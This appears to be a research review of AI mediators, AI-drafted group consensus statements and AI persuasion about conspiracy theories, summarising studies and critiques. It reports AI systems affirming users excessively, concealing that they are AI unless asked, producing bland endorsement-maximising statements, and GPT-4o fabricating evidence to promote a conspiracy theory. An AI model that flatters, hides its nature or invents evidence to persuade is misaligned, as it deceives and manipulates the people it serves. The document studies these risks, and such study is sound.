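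The model's scores are only a rough guide to what people would see in the same messages. Hale and Gratch asked crowd workers to rate 50 of the sellers' messages and compared their average ratings with the model's. The correlation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was .58 for anger, .10 for sadness and .03 for fear. We should therefore treat the negative score as an imperfect measure of anger and draw no conclusions about fear.

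Scoring may be harder still in other cultures. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues used GPT-4o's readings of emotion in American disputes to predict how satisfied people felt afterwards. Their model explained about 24% of the variation in satisfaction in other American disputes, but only 5% in disputes between South Africans. They could not tell whether GPT-4o had misread the South Africans' emotions or whether emotion works differently there.

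We could not know what a seller felt even from a perfect reading of his words. One of the AI mediator's messages asked the parties to choose between an apology with store credit and a return with a full refund. A seller who answers will write about returns and store credit, so he will sound less angry even if he isn't. The fall in the score could mean that sellers felt relieved, that they were holding back their anger, or just that the mediator had changed the subject. Asking sellers how angry they felt would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

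### Too few disputes to compare settlement rates

| Condition | Disputes | Ended without agreement | Mediator messages per dispute | Opportunities used to propose a trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 55 | 26 (47.3%) | 7.1 | 38% |
| No mediator | 59 | 32 (54.2%) | none | none |
| Novice human mediator | 50 | 29 (58.0%) | 6.2 | 7% |

Disputes with the AI mediator failed least often, but differences as large as these would arise by chance in about half of such experiments (p = .53). This doesn't show that the AI mediator made no difference, because the experiment was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. A standard formula gives the number of disputes, n, that researchers need in each group:

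n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, the risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference.

With 0.473 and 0.580 in the formula, the part in square brackets is about 0.493 and the squared difference is about 0.0114, so researchers would need about 340 disputes in each group to distinguish 47.3% from 58.0%. Hale and Gratch had 55 and 50, so they could expect to detect a fall from 58% to about 32%, but not a much smaller one.

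Halving the difference between the rates makes the necessary sample about four times as large, because the difference is squared in the calculation. Comparing the AI mediator with no mediator, where the observed gap was only about 7 percentage points, would take about 800 disputes in each group. A sales platform that doesn't have a mediator yet would care most about this comparison.

The 95% confidence interval for the comparison with human mediators runs from about 30 percentage points fewer failures with the AI to about 8 points more. This range is too wide to give much support to either enthusiasm or scepticism about AI mediators.

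The use of GPT-4o as the buyer also complicates the settlement results. Without a mediator, 54% of these disputes failed, three times the rate for pairs of people in KODIS. The difference in bonuses can hardly explain this, because KODIS participants still got a small bonus after a walkout and these sellers got nothing. The most likely reason is that GPT-4o was harder to settle with than most people are. GPT-4o could also walk away, so a mediator could raise the settlement rate by changing GPT-4o's responses without changing any person's mind. The emotion results avoid this problem because they come only from the sellers' messages, but those sellers were still arguing with an AI.

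### Trades and who gained from them

The clearest difference between the mediators was that the AI suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. In one message, the AI asked whether the parties would accept either a return for a full refund, with the buyer paying the postage, or a partial refund, with the buyer keeping the jersey. Both parties would also update their reviews. One human mediator told the parties that they would have to make some compromises, which was true but gave them little to discuss.

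A trade can produce *joint gains*, which are increases in the two parties' combined points. How much they can gain depends on how far their priorities differ. Hale and Gratch measured this with *integrative potential*:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| × |s|)

Here b and s are the lists of points that the buyer and seller gave to the issues. To find b · s, we multiply the two sides' points on each issue and add up the results. The length |b| is the square root of the sum of the buyer's squared points, and |s| is the same for the seller. The integrative potential is 0 if both sides divide their points in the same way and 1 if they care about completely different issues.

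For the model buyer and a seller with average priorities, the integrative potential is only about 0.08, because both care most about the refund. It would rise to about 0.6 if the seller instead gave 70 points to getting the buyer's review removed and 10 to each other issue. That seller could give a full refund in exchange for removing the review and come out 60 points ahead, while the buyer would gain 43.

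Hale and Gratch tested whether the AI mediator's advantage over the human mediators grew with integrative potential. The evidence was marginal for joint points (p = .056), a little stronger for the sellers' own points (p = .04), and weaker for the buyer's (p = .16). So sellers with the AI mediator seem to have got more of what they had said they wanted when a good trade was available. This is the study's best evidence that the AI mediator did not calm people at their own expense.

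The evidence is still limited. Disputes that didn't settle scored zero, so a seller's average could rise because more disputes settled, even if the terms were no better. Hale and Gratch compared these averages only with those under human mediators, so the comparison doesn't show that sellers did better than they would have done alone. The sellers' priorities were also not very stable, as the rankings they gave after the dispute had an average correlation of only .58 with their first ones. Some sellers may have forgotten their first answers, and others may have changed their minds. A mediator that changed what sellers cared about could leave them with a deal that scored well on the old ranking and badly on the new one, or the reverse.

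The points also omit some of what people care about. A seller could earn points for receiving an apology but lost none for giving one, so going by points alone, he should always have apologised if that helped to secure a deal. But people who have just been called liars are usually reluctant to apologise.

### What the study can tell us about harm

Hale and Gratch did not test for manipulation, but they had a model sort the mediators' messages by purpose. The AI mediator mentioned timing more often than the humans did. Mentioning timing can be harmless, as when the AI proposed that the seller remove his review on the same day as the buyer's apology. But a mention of timing could also be an invented deadline, and the sorting did not distinguish between the two. Neither of the two AI messages that Hale and Gratch print appears to contain a trick, but they are too few to show that the rest were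 honest.

The experiment also did not test whether rewarding agreements teaches a model to manipulate, because Hale and Gratch used a general-purpose model that they had not trained on settlements. Only the human mediators could earn a bonus for agreements. Their disputes failed most often, which suggests that a financial incentive does little to help mediators who don't know how to settle disputes.

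We also don't know whether the sellers endorsed their agreements. The original KODIS task includes a questionnaire on whether people thought they got a good deal, found the process fair, lost face, and would deal with the other person again. According to Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, these feelings predict later behaviour, such as whether people keep an agreement, better than the objective terms do. Hale and Gratch do not report this measure, and they did not contact the sellers again. Only 29 disputes with the AI mediator ended in agreement, so even if all 29 sellers had said they were content, the true rate of regret could still have been about 10%.

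The scenario is also limited because each side reads its own version of the listing, so there is no fact about who was right or whose anger was justified. Calming a seller who has cheated someone is very different from calming one who has been falsely accused, but the experiment does not separate the two cases. It also measured only the seller's emotions, so it does not show what the same messages would do to a human buyer who had lost her money.

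### How observers judge AI mediators

In most earlier studies, observers judged what an AI mediator would say, but the parties never saw it. In work reported in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (2025) and again in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 read 1,782 finished KODIS disputes message by message and rate how much each dispute needed a mediator. Its average rating was 5.5 out of 10 in disputes that later failed and 3.2 in those that settled. They then showed 106 people one intervention by a model and one by a novice human, without saying which was which, and 71 thought the model's would be more effective.

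In a second study, Hale, Kim and colleagues had novice human mediators join 98 live disputes between people. The parties settled 81% of the disputes in which the mediator said something and 77% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediators also had a higher opinion of their own helpfulness than the parties did, which is a reason not to rely on any mediator's own account of its success.

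The researchers then asked GPT-4o when it would have intervened in the same disputes. When the novice's timing was closer to the model's, 11% of disputes failed, compared with 29% when it was further away. This seems to support the model's timing, though how closely the two matched may depend on how the dispute was going. In a friendly chat, neither the novice nor the model has reason to intervene, so their timing matches perfectly and the parties settle anyway. A second measure compared their reasons for intervening and excluded chats where the novice stayed silent. Similar reasons were also associated with fewer failures (p = .013). This partly answers the objection, but some disputes may be easier both to understand and to settle.

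Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *Robots in the Middle*, wrote 50 short disputes on subjects such as missing parcels and noisy dogs. For each dispute, GPT-4o and some of the researchers, none of whom had mediation experience, chose a type of intervention and wrote a message. Evaluators, who also had no mediation experience, compared the responses without knowing who had written them. They preferred GPT-4o's message in 60% of cases and thought it at least as good in 84%. The results for choice of intervention were much closer, with GPT-4o preferred in 22 cases, the humans in 19, and 9 draws. The researchers also checked GPT-4o's messages for harmful content and invented facts, and found neither.

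One example shows why a preferred message may not be a better one. Party A asks Party B to delete a picture of A from social media, and B refuses and makes fun of A. The human mediator tells B to delete the picture because keeping it without A's consent is illegal. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which asks everyone to be respectful and suggests that B post an image that A and B both find funny.

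Tan and colleagues explain that evaluators gave lower ratings to humans who assigned blame or pushed a specific solution, since mediators are usually not supposed to do either. The human's legal claim might also be wrong in some places. But A complained about consent, and GPT-4o's reply doesn't mention it. An outside reader can easily prefer the more pleasant message because the picture is not of them. A neutral mediator could have restated the complaint and told both parties where to find the rules on removing pictures.

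### A mediator that agrees too readily

Soothing someone doesn't always make them give way. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, studied preparation for mediation, in which a mediator talks to one party alone before the parties meet. Thirty-eight students played a flatmate in a disagreement about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to an AI system built on GPT-4o and 18 to a professional human mediator, for eight to ten minutes.

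Trust in the mediator and confidence that the outcome would be good for everyone rose by similar amounts in both groups. The AI system was better than the human mediators at working out the students' preferences. But 36.6% of its messages affirmed something the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages, and several students found it too positive. Students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI, by an average of 0.20 on a five-point scale, and as less important after talking to a human mediator, by 0.36.

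If affirmation caused the difference, this is close to an instrumental side effect, because the system affirms people to gain their trust and in doing so makes them less willing to compromise with someone who isn't part of the conversation. A platform that affirmed all three flatmates separately could leave each more satisfied with the mediator but further from an agreement. However, the groups were small, and the two kinds of mediator differed in many other ways. A firmer position is also not always worse. A student who cannot sleep may be right to decide that quiet hours matter more than she had thought.

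Bergen and Kraus then changed the instructions so that the AI would question vague answers and ask whether the student's hopes were realistic. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 16.8% of messages. The students still became more confident about negotiating, but the rise in trust was smaller and no longer significant. Bergen and Kraus do not report whether these students became more flexible, and the students did not go on to negotiate in either study.

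One encouraging result is that the researchers found an unwanted habit by counting it over whole conversations, then largely removed it with a few lines of instructions. Checking messages one at a time had not worked. In the first study, a second model reviewed every message before the student saw it and rejected only 2.6%, since one friendly remark rarely looks like a problem. A developer worried about soothing should probably count it over whole conversations too.

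Bergen and Kraus also told the model not to mention that it was an AI when it introduced itself, but to admit it if asked. This may make the conversation feel more natural, but a person who doesn't ask may trust the mediator in the mistaken belief that it is human.

### Quarrels with simulated people

In two studies from 2025, models played the disputants as well as the mediator. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) collected 737 angry Reddit discussions, had models write mediating messages, and used a separate small language model to predict how the users would reply. The predicted replies contained fewer hostile words and exclamation marks, but were hardly less argumentative. We would expect this pattern if mediation made people politer without settling anything, but the predicted replies may not resemble those of real Reddit users.

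Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated mediation in 330 real Chinese civil disputes in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*. When they gave the parties no strategy, all the parties accepted the outcome in 82% of cases, with an average satisfaction of about 55 out of 100. When they told every party to put the others' interests first, acceptance rose to 97% but satisfaction was about 53. When they told the parties to look for solutions that suited everyone, acceptance was 99% and satisfaction was 61.

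Chen and colleagues call the second result surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. The last two groups differed in satisfaction but hardly in acceptance. A developer looking only at settlement rates would therefore rate a mediator that made people more accommodating almost as highly as one that solved their problems. The satisfaction scores are uncertain, however, because a model produced them and even legal experts agreed only weakly about how satisfied the parties were.

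### Products in use

Companies and courts are moving ahead with AI mediators before larger experiments have been done. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* profiles Dyspute.ai, an AI mediator whose founder, Renee Jackson, launched a test version in March 2025. She built it for disputes, such as those over unreturned deposits and refunds, that rarely reach a mediator because mediation costs too much. People in these disputes would often have no mediator otherwise, so comparing the AI with trained professionals would set the wrong standard.

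Other tools do part of a mediator's work. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) describes Rechtwijzer, a Dutch system that collected the parties' positions and priorities, identified points of agreement and recommended solutions. Writing for Ohio State University's law school, Vertin (2024) lists OurFamilyWizard, a platform for separated parents, among services that use AI in a setting like mediation.

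Separated parents have to keep dealing with each other, so if one parent keeps giving up weekends after the software softens her messages, the calendar will show the pattern. The companies that run such services already hold these records and could compare parents who use the AI feature with similar parents who do not. Fewer angry messages from a parent would be evidence that the feature helps only if she had not also stopped asking for what the court order gives her.

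## Experiments with AI-written group statements

An AI mediator can also work with a larger group, by writing a statement that its members can all endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested such a system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, who considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, called the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People liked its statements, and their groups were less divided afterwards. The system's only objective was to write statements that people would endorse, so the change in their opinions was a side effect. This change was good if better arguments had persuaded people, but not if they had simply given in to the majority.

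### From opinions to a statement

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The language model Chinchilla used these opinions to write 16 candidate statements. A second model, the *reward model*, predicted from each person's opinion how much that person would agree with each candidate. The system combined these predictions into a group score for each candidate and kept the one with the highest score. The researchers had trained Chinchilla on statements that people rated as high in quality, and the reward model on ratings that showed which of two statements each person agreed with more.

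To combine the predictions, they used a formula from welfare economics:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, and α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied people get. (The formula takes a different form when α is 1.) If α is 0, W is the average. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score. Suppose four people would give statement A a 7 out of 7 and the fifth would give it a 2, while all five would give statement B a 5. A wins by 6 to 5 when α is 0, but B wins by 5 to about 4.7 when α is 2. In practice, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the settings they compared, perhaps because the statements with the best average already took dissenters into account.

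The Habermas Machine replaced the formula with a simulated election and let people criticise the result. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. The first model writes 16 candidate statements, and the second predicts how each person would rank them.
3. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
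4. People rank these statements themselves. Each person then privately writes a critique of the one that comes first.
5. The system writes revised statements using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. People rank them, then choose between the best revised statement and the best initial one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares candidates in pairs. A candidate that beats all the others wins, and near-identical candidates don't split the vote. Tessler and colleagues call this fair because each person's vote has equal weight. But if three people out of five share a favourite, it wins however much the other two dislike it. Any protection for the minority therefore has to come from how the first model drafts the candidates and uses the critiques, or from the majority's willingness to accept concessions.

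### Better drafts and smaller divisions

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to write statements for the others. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, though the system took seconds and they took several minutes. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

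People preferred the revised statements to the initial ones in 64% to 68% of comparisons, but this might have been only because they had put more work into the revised ones. The researchers therefore ran another experiment, in which people compared statements that incorporated their critiques with statements that did not. The groups ranked the statements with critiques incorporated higher, so the critiques did improve the statements.

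To measure division, the researchers asked people before and after the session whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". Their index of *group agreement* is the gap between the percentage who agree and the percentage who disagree. In a group of five, it is 20 points for a three-to-two split and 60 for a four-to-one split, so one person joining the majority raises it by 40 points. In the main experiments, with 1,692 people, it rose by about 8 points on average, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. In the first of these experiments, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

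The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, over three weekly sessions. Group agreement rose there too. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population, and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. The evidence for shifts was weaker on the minimum wage, national pride and net zero, and opinions on Brexit did not move.

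Real citizens' assemblies also hear from experts, but this one did not. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine gives participants no information and is only for people who are already informed. If several members of a group believe the same false claim about asylum seekers, the system may write it into their statement, and they may all endorse it.

These results come from older models. Tessler and colleagues found that their specially trained version of Chinchilla did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model they had only prompted. Current models may write better statements than either, but that would not explain why people's opinions converged.

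### What changed people's opinions

People may have found that a well-drafted statement gave them better reasons, learned something from what the others thought, or wanted to agree with their group. The study includes several comparisons that help to separate these explanations, but each leaves something open:

| Comparison | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI's statements and human mediators' statements | People preferred the AI's 56% of the time | Whether better drafting changes opinions, since everyone read both |
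| Group statements and other members' own opinions | Views converged only in groups that read group statements | Whether the statements were more informative or put more pressure on people |
| Statements that used critiques and statements that ignored them | People preferred those that used critiques | Whether using the critiques changed opinions |
| Groups that saw more or fewer statements on the majority's side | No link with movement towards the majority | Whether the winning statement alone put pressure on people |

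In the second and most useful comparison, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but never saw a group statement, and group agreement did not change. Learning other people's views is therefore not enough to bring a group closer to agreement, at least when people read those views as separate paragraphs.

However, adding a group statement changes several things at once. It organises the arguments and uses "we", and people learn that it won a vote. The people who read only each other's opinions also skipped the critiques. A group statement can also hide that two people disagree, which five separate opinions would show. People may have converged because the statement was clearer, or because it made their group look more united than it was.

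Some evidence suggests that people endorsed the statements because they were well drafted. In 60.3% of rounds, people reported that their view had not changed. In 66.6%, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Both must be true in at least a quarter of rounds, so people often thought the statement expressed an unchanged view better than they had. But this doesn't explain why other people's views did change. In the comparison with human mediators, views converged by a similar amount when the human's statement won, which suggests that the AI's drafting was not essential to the convergence.

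People's endorsement of the statements depended partly on whether the system had taken their opinions into account. In the 2022 study, Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out when generating certain statements. Those members agreed with the statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but thought them about equally well written. People who mainly wanted to go along with the group would have had little reason to make this distinction. However, the test covers only what people endorse, not what they come to believe.

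Pressure to conform could help explain why the group's average opinion moved towards the majority in the study by Tessler and colleagues. They estimated that the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group, so the average would have moved slightly towards the minority if everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards the statement. Members of the minority may have felt outnumbered, but they may also have held their views less firmly or found the majority's arguments better. The researchers' measure of a statement's position is also rough, so this is only weak evidence of pressure to conform.

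The asylum question suggests that conformity can't explain all the changes in opinion. Support for easier entry rose from 39% to 51%, which we would not expect if groups had deferred to their majorities, though it could happen if many people began as neutral. Perhaps the arguments for easier entry were better, or perhaps the model wrote them more attractively. The researchers found no significant link between how far the statements leaned towards a position and how many people moved to it. That reduces the concern about political bias in the model, but a statement can lean neither way overall and still present one side's reasons more persuasively.

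A better test would give two sets of people the same statement, telling one set that their group had voted for it and the other that an outsider had drafted it. If the first set changed their opinions more, the difference would show how much the group's approval mattered. Researchers should also measure opinions again a month later. Tessler and colleagues measured them immediately after the session, so we don't know how many participants would still have endorsed what they agreed to.

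The system may also have had an incentive to change people's minds. The reward model learned from rankings that people gave after reading the statements, so a statement that won people over would have counted as a success, whether it used good arguments or misleading ones. The Habermas Machine had limited scope to exploit this incentive because it chose each statement for immediate support and did not plan across rounds. A system that talked to each member for an hour would have more scope to do so. Bakker and colleagues warn that a system able to persuade people could learn to present arguments in a manipulative or coercive way.

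### Minority views and false consensus

Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight the statements gave the minority. They used a model that turns text into a list of numbers, drew a line from the numbers for "I agree" to those for "I disagree", and calculated where each opinion and statement fell along it. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. The initial statements gave it a weight of 0.29, and the revised statements gave it 0.36. If the majority's opinions averaged 80 on this line and the minority's averaged 20, the initial statements would fall at about 63 and the revised ones at about 58.

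The measure shows roughly how far a text leans to one side, but not which demands it includes. For example, Bakker and colleagues, testing the 2022 system, asked people whether the country should lower speed limits. One person thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 miles an hour in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. A second wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel use and deaths. A third was mostly happy with the limits as they were. The system wrote that current limits are appropriate, and called for stricter enforcement near schools and for teaching drivers how speed affects fuel use and pollution.

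Two of the three people had asked for some limits to be lowered, but the statement includes no such proposal. It includes the second person's concern about pollution but omits the policy that person wanted. Bakker and colleagues chose the example at random from the divided groups whose statements drew on three opinions, but one example can't show how often this happens. The critique stage added in 2024 would have let the second person object.

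*False consensus* occurs when a statement makes a group seem to agree more than it does. The 2022 study found that in 40.8% of rounds with divided groups, the system produced at least one statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. Some of these statements must have identified real common ground, but others may have been so vague that people read them in opposite ways. Researchers could check by asking each person who endorsed a statement what it implies for a particular case, such as whether the speed limit outside a school should be 20 or 30. Different answers would show that people agreed on the wording but not on the policy.

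*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a more direct test of what summaries leave out. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten social questions, had several language models summarise sets of different sizes, and gathered 4,500 assessments of the summaries from individual people's perspectives. The models tended to under-represent minority positions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which supports this use of AI, cites evidence that such summaries also depend on the order in which the model receives the opinions, so a person's influence might depend on when they submitted theirs.

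This is consistent with the weights Tessler and colleagues found, because their system had special training and a round of critiques, and their groups had no more than five members. But a government consulting thousands of people might well use an ordinary model to summarise the responses, and it would be unsafe to assume that the summary treated minorities as well as the Habermas Machine seems to have done. A simple check is to shuffle the order of the opinions, run the model again and see whether the same views appear in the summary.

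In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a system built to maximise endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland statements. That would be reward hacking, because everyone would endorse a text that settled nothing. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, combining these into ten statements and combining those into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

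This would make errors easier to trace, but it could also leave out minority views. Suppose that 100 of the residents oppose a plan. If one sits at each table, every table may produce a statement that omits the objection, which then never reaches the next level. If they fill ten tables of their own, ten statements will oppose the plan. The organisers would need to try several seating arrangements before claiming that the result represented the residents.

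### Whether agreement is the right aim

Some critics think the system has the wrong goal. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* (2026), argues that the designers decided that agreement was the point of democracy before anyone took part, and then treated agreement as evidence that deliberation had worked. The criticism applies most clearly to the endorsement ratings, which the researchers trained the system to maximise. They did not train it to make opinions converge, but when opinions did converge, they presented this as a success without showing that people's opinions had become better informed.

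Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that a deliberation can succeed without an agreement if it improves people's arguments or makes the eventual decision more legitimate. In his view, the Habermas Machine counts as a failure unless it produces an agreement. He adds that its designers misread Habermas. On his reading, Habermas thinks that people should argue with a willingness to agree but don't have to reach agreement, and that every outcome stays open to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes a similar reading to Volpe.

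Two of Palomo Hernández's other objections are weaker. He calls the system's standard of fairness utilitarian, but his evidence is the averaging formula from 2022, and the 2024 system uses ranked votes instead. He also objects that participants had no control over the agenda, since a language model wrote the questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. That is a fair criticism of the experiments, but as he acknowledges, a group using the system could choose its own questions.

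Tessler and colleagues reply that "common ground" need not mean agreement on the issue. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* defines it as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. They regard the system's statements as proposals that people can amend or reject. A statement could include both what the group agrees on and what it disagrees on, and people could then vote or negotiate about the disagreement. This answers the claim that a group statement must always hide disagreement. But the system selects statements for endorsement, so it will describe a disagreement only when people prefer a text that does so. A developer who wants disagreements recorded should require it, for example by adding a section to every statement where the minority can say in its own words what it still rejects.

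Palomo Hernández's most serious objection is that participants write alone and never argue with each other, so nobody can ask another member to defend a claim. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the friction the system avoids is useful, because disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others value. He points out that the study did not measure whether people came to trust or respect each other more, so it can't show whether the system resolved tensions or created "the illusion of consensus". He also worries that people who consider an AI neutral will examine its statements less carefully.

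The designers concede part of this in their essay. Private mediation loses some of the trust and empathy that people build face to face, and a policy may fail in practice if the people who approved it don't trust each other. This matters more to neighbours who will share a garden for years than to strangers answering a government consultation. But writing in private also prevents anyone from dominating the discussion, and people may be more honest when others can't judge them. The designers also report that participants usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure. Those answers are reassuring about pressure that people notice, but people don't always know why they changed their minds.

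Some AI systems leave people to argue with each other directly. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages in online conversations between political opponents. The user could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. When one person had the assistant, the other thought the conversation was better, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views in public. Their policy positions did not change, so a developer who measured success by whether opinions converged would have judged the assistant a failure.

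Wichers goes further than the other critics. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, she argues that no improvement to the objective could make a consensus-seeking system suitable for democracy, because some values, such as liberty and equality, really conflict. She thinks AI should instead show people where they disagree and leave the decision to politics. Her example is a Japanese party, Team Mirai, whose chatbot collected more than 6,000 suggestions from voters. The party then chose which concerns to represent, and voters could judge that choice at the election.

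This division of labour suits national politics, where parliaments already make the final decisions. It suits a residents' association less well, because the members must agree on one budget, and leaving the question open favours those who like the current budget. For the association, a statement that most members can accept is useful, provided it also records who could not accept it. Another option is to give a group several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on selecting a set of statements that represents a group's opinions proportionally. It also describes Pol.is, a platform that maps where people agree and disagree.

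All of these methods depend on people saying what they think. The final statement had no consequences in the experiments, so people had little reason to exaggerate. In a real decision, a resident who wants a speed limit of 25 miles an hour might ask for 15 so that the group statement favors a lower limit. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for more research on it.

Taking part also requires time, because people have to read, write and return for each round. *Habermolt* proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf instead. The people represented would then avoid any pressure from the discussion, but would also learn nothing from it. Unless they checked what their representatives had accepted, a group could reach a consensus that none of its members had read.

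## Trials of AI persuasion for widely accepted causes

An AI mediator should leave the terms to the parties, and the Habermas Machine builds its statements from what group members have written. Other AI systems argue for a conclusion that someone chose before the conversation. Most people may still welcome that conclusion, for example that the moon landings were real or that a children's charity deserves a donation. Trials of these systems mainly measure how well they persuade, but in several the researchers also varied the means of persuasion, so we can compare facts with sympathy, stories and pressure.

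### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a conversation with an AI made people much less sure of a conspiracy theory they believed, and that the change lasted at least two months. This went against a common view that such beliefs meet psychological needs and that evidence has little effect on them. But the result did not show whether the facts the AI supplied caused the change, because the AI was also friendly and patient, and the researchers had introduced it as neutral.

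Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, took the treatment apart. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model condensed this into a single statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with GPT-4 and rated it again. The 1,290 people in the first experiment started at about 82 on average. Each group had a slightly different conversation:

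| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the AI argued with facts and reasons | 10.9 |
| The AI had instructions to inform people, not to persuade them | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its messages short | 13.8 |
| People heard that they were entering a debate | 11.9 |
| People heard that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

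Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without facts, the AI still said that the theory was false, then usually asked people to think about those affected, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks, or told stories about other false beliefs. Warmth seems to have contributed little. A model rated this version's first messages as warm as the standard version's, while the version that only informed people was much less warm and worked about as well as the standard one.

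The comparison can detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points or more, so telling people that the AI would try to persuade them may have left the effect unchanged or cut it in half. Even half the effect would be useful, so a developer who wants to correct false beliefs has no strong reason to hide that aim.

In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. A single message written for each person lowered belief by 11.8 points. One message cannot wear anybody down, so the worry about a mediator that asks fifteen times for the same concession does not apply to most of this effect.

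We can't tell from these averages whether any one person responded to a good reason or mostly deferred to the AI. Suppose two people believed that the flag on the moon was waving in the wind, and each person's belief drops 15 points. One reads that a rod along the top held the flag out, and sees that this answers her reason for doubt. The other skims a long message and decides that a machine that gives so many details must be right.

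There is some evidence that people both deferred to the AI and reasoned about what it said. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point trust scale, so deference probably played a part. But belief still fell by about 11 points among people with low trust. Halving the length of the messages did not weaken the effect, which counts against the idea that the amount of text overwhelmed people. In the 2024 data, people who described themselves as willing to revise their beliefs changed more, as we would expect if they were reasoning, although they answered those questions only after the conversation.

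In this task, emotional appeals worked much worse than evidence, so a developer who rewarded the AI for reducing conspiracy beliefs would probably have ended up with a system that gives evidence. However, the experiment did not test lying.

### The same method with false facts

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested persuasion by an AI that had permission to lie. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when arguing for it. The ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive as that version in both directions, and it almost always agreed to promote the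 theory.

One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o invented evidence for this, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. After another conversation corrected the false claims, their confidence fell to 10%. This is an extreme example, but on average, participants who had heard arguments for a conspiracy also believed it less after the correction than they had at the start.

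That is good news about repairing the damage, though it may also mean that some people follow whichever claims they read last. But a drop below the starting point can be rational, because learning that an AI had to lie to defend a theory is a reason to doubt the theory.

Before the correction, the people whom the AI had misled rated its arguments as stronger and its tone as more collaborative than did people who had heard the case against the theory. They also thought it had given them more new information, and they found it no more biased. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose more. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore have picked the system that lied. One explanation for the higher ratings is that the AI was agreeing with something these people already partly suspected.

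Truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a theory was more likely to produce a very large change. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The researchers also had people write mock social media posts. Conversations against a theory improved these posts a great deal, while those in favour of it had little effect.

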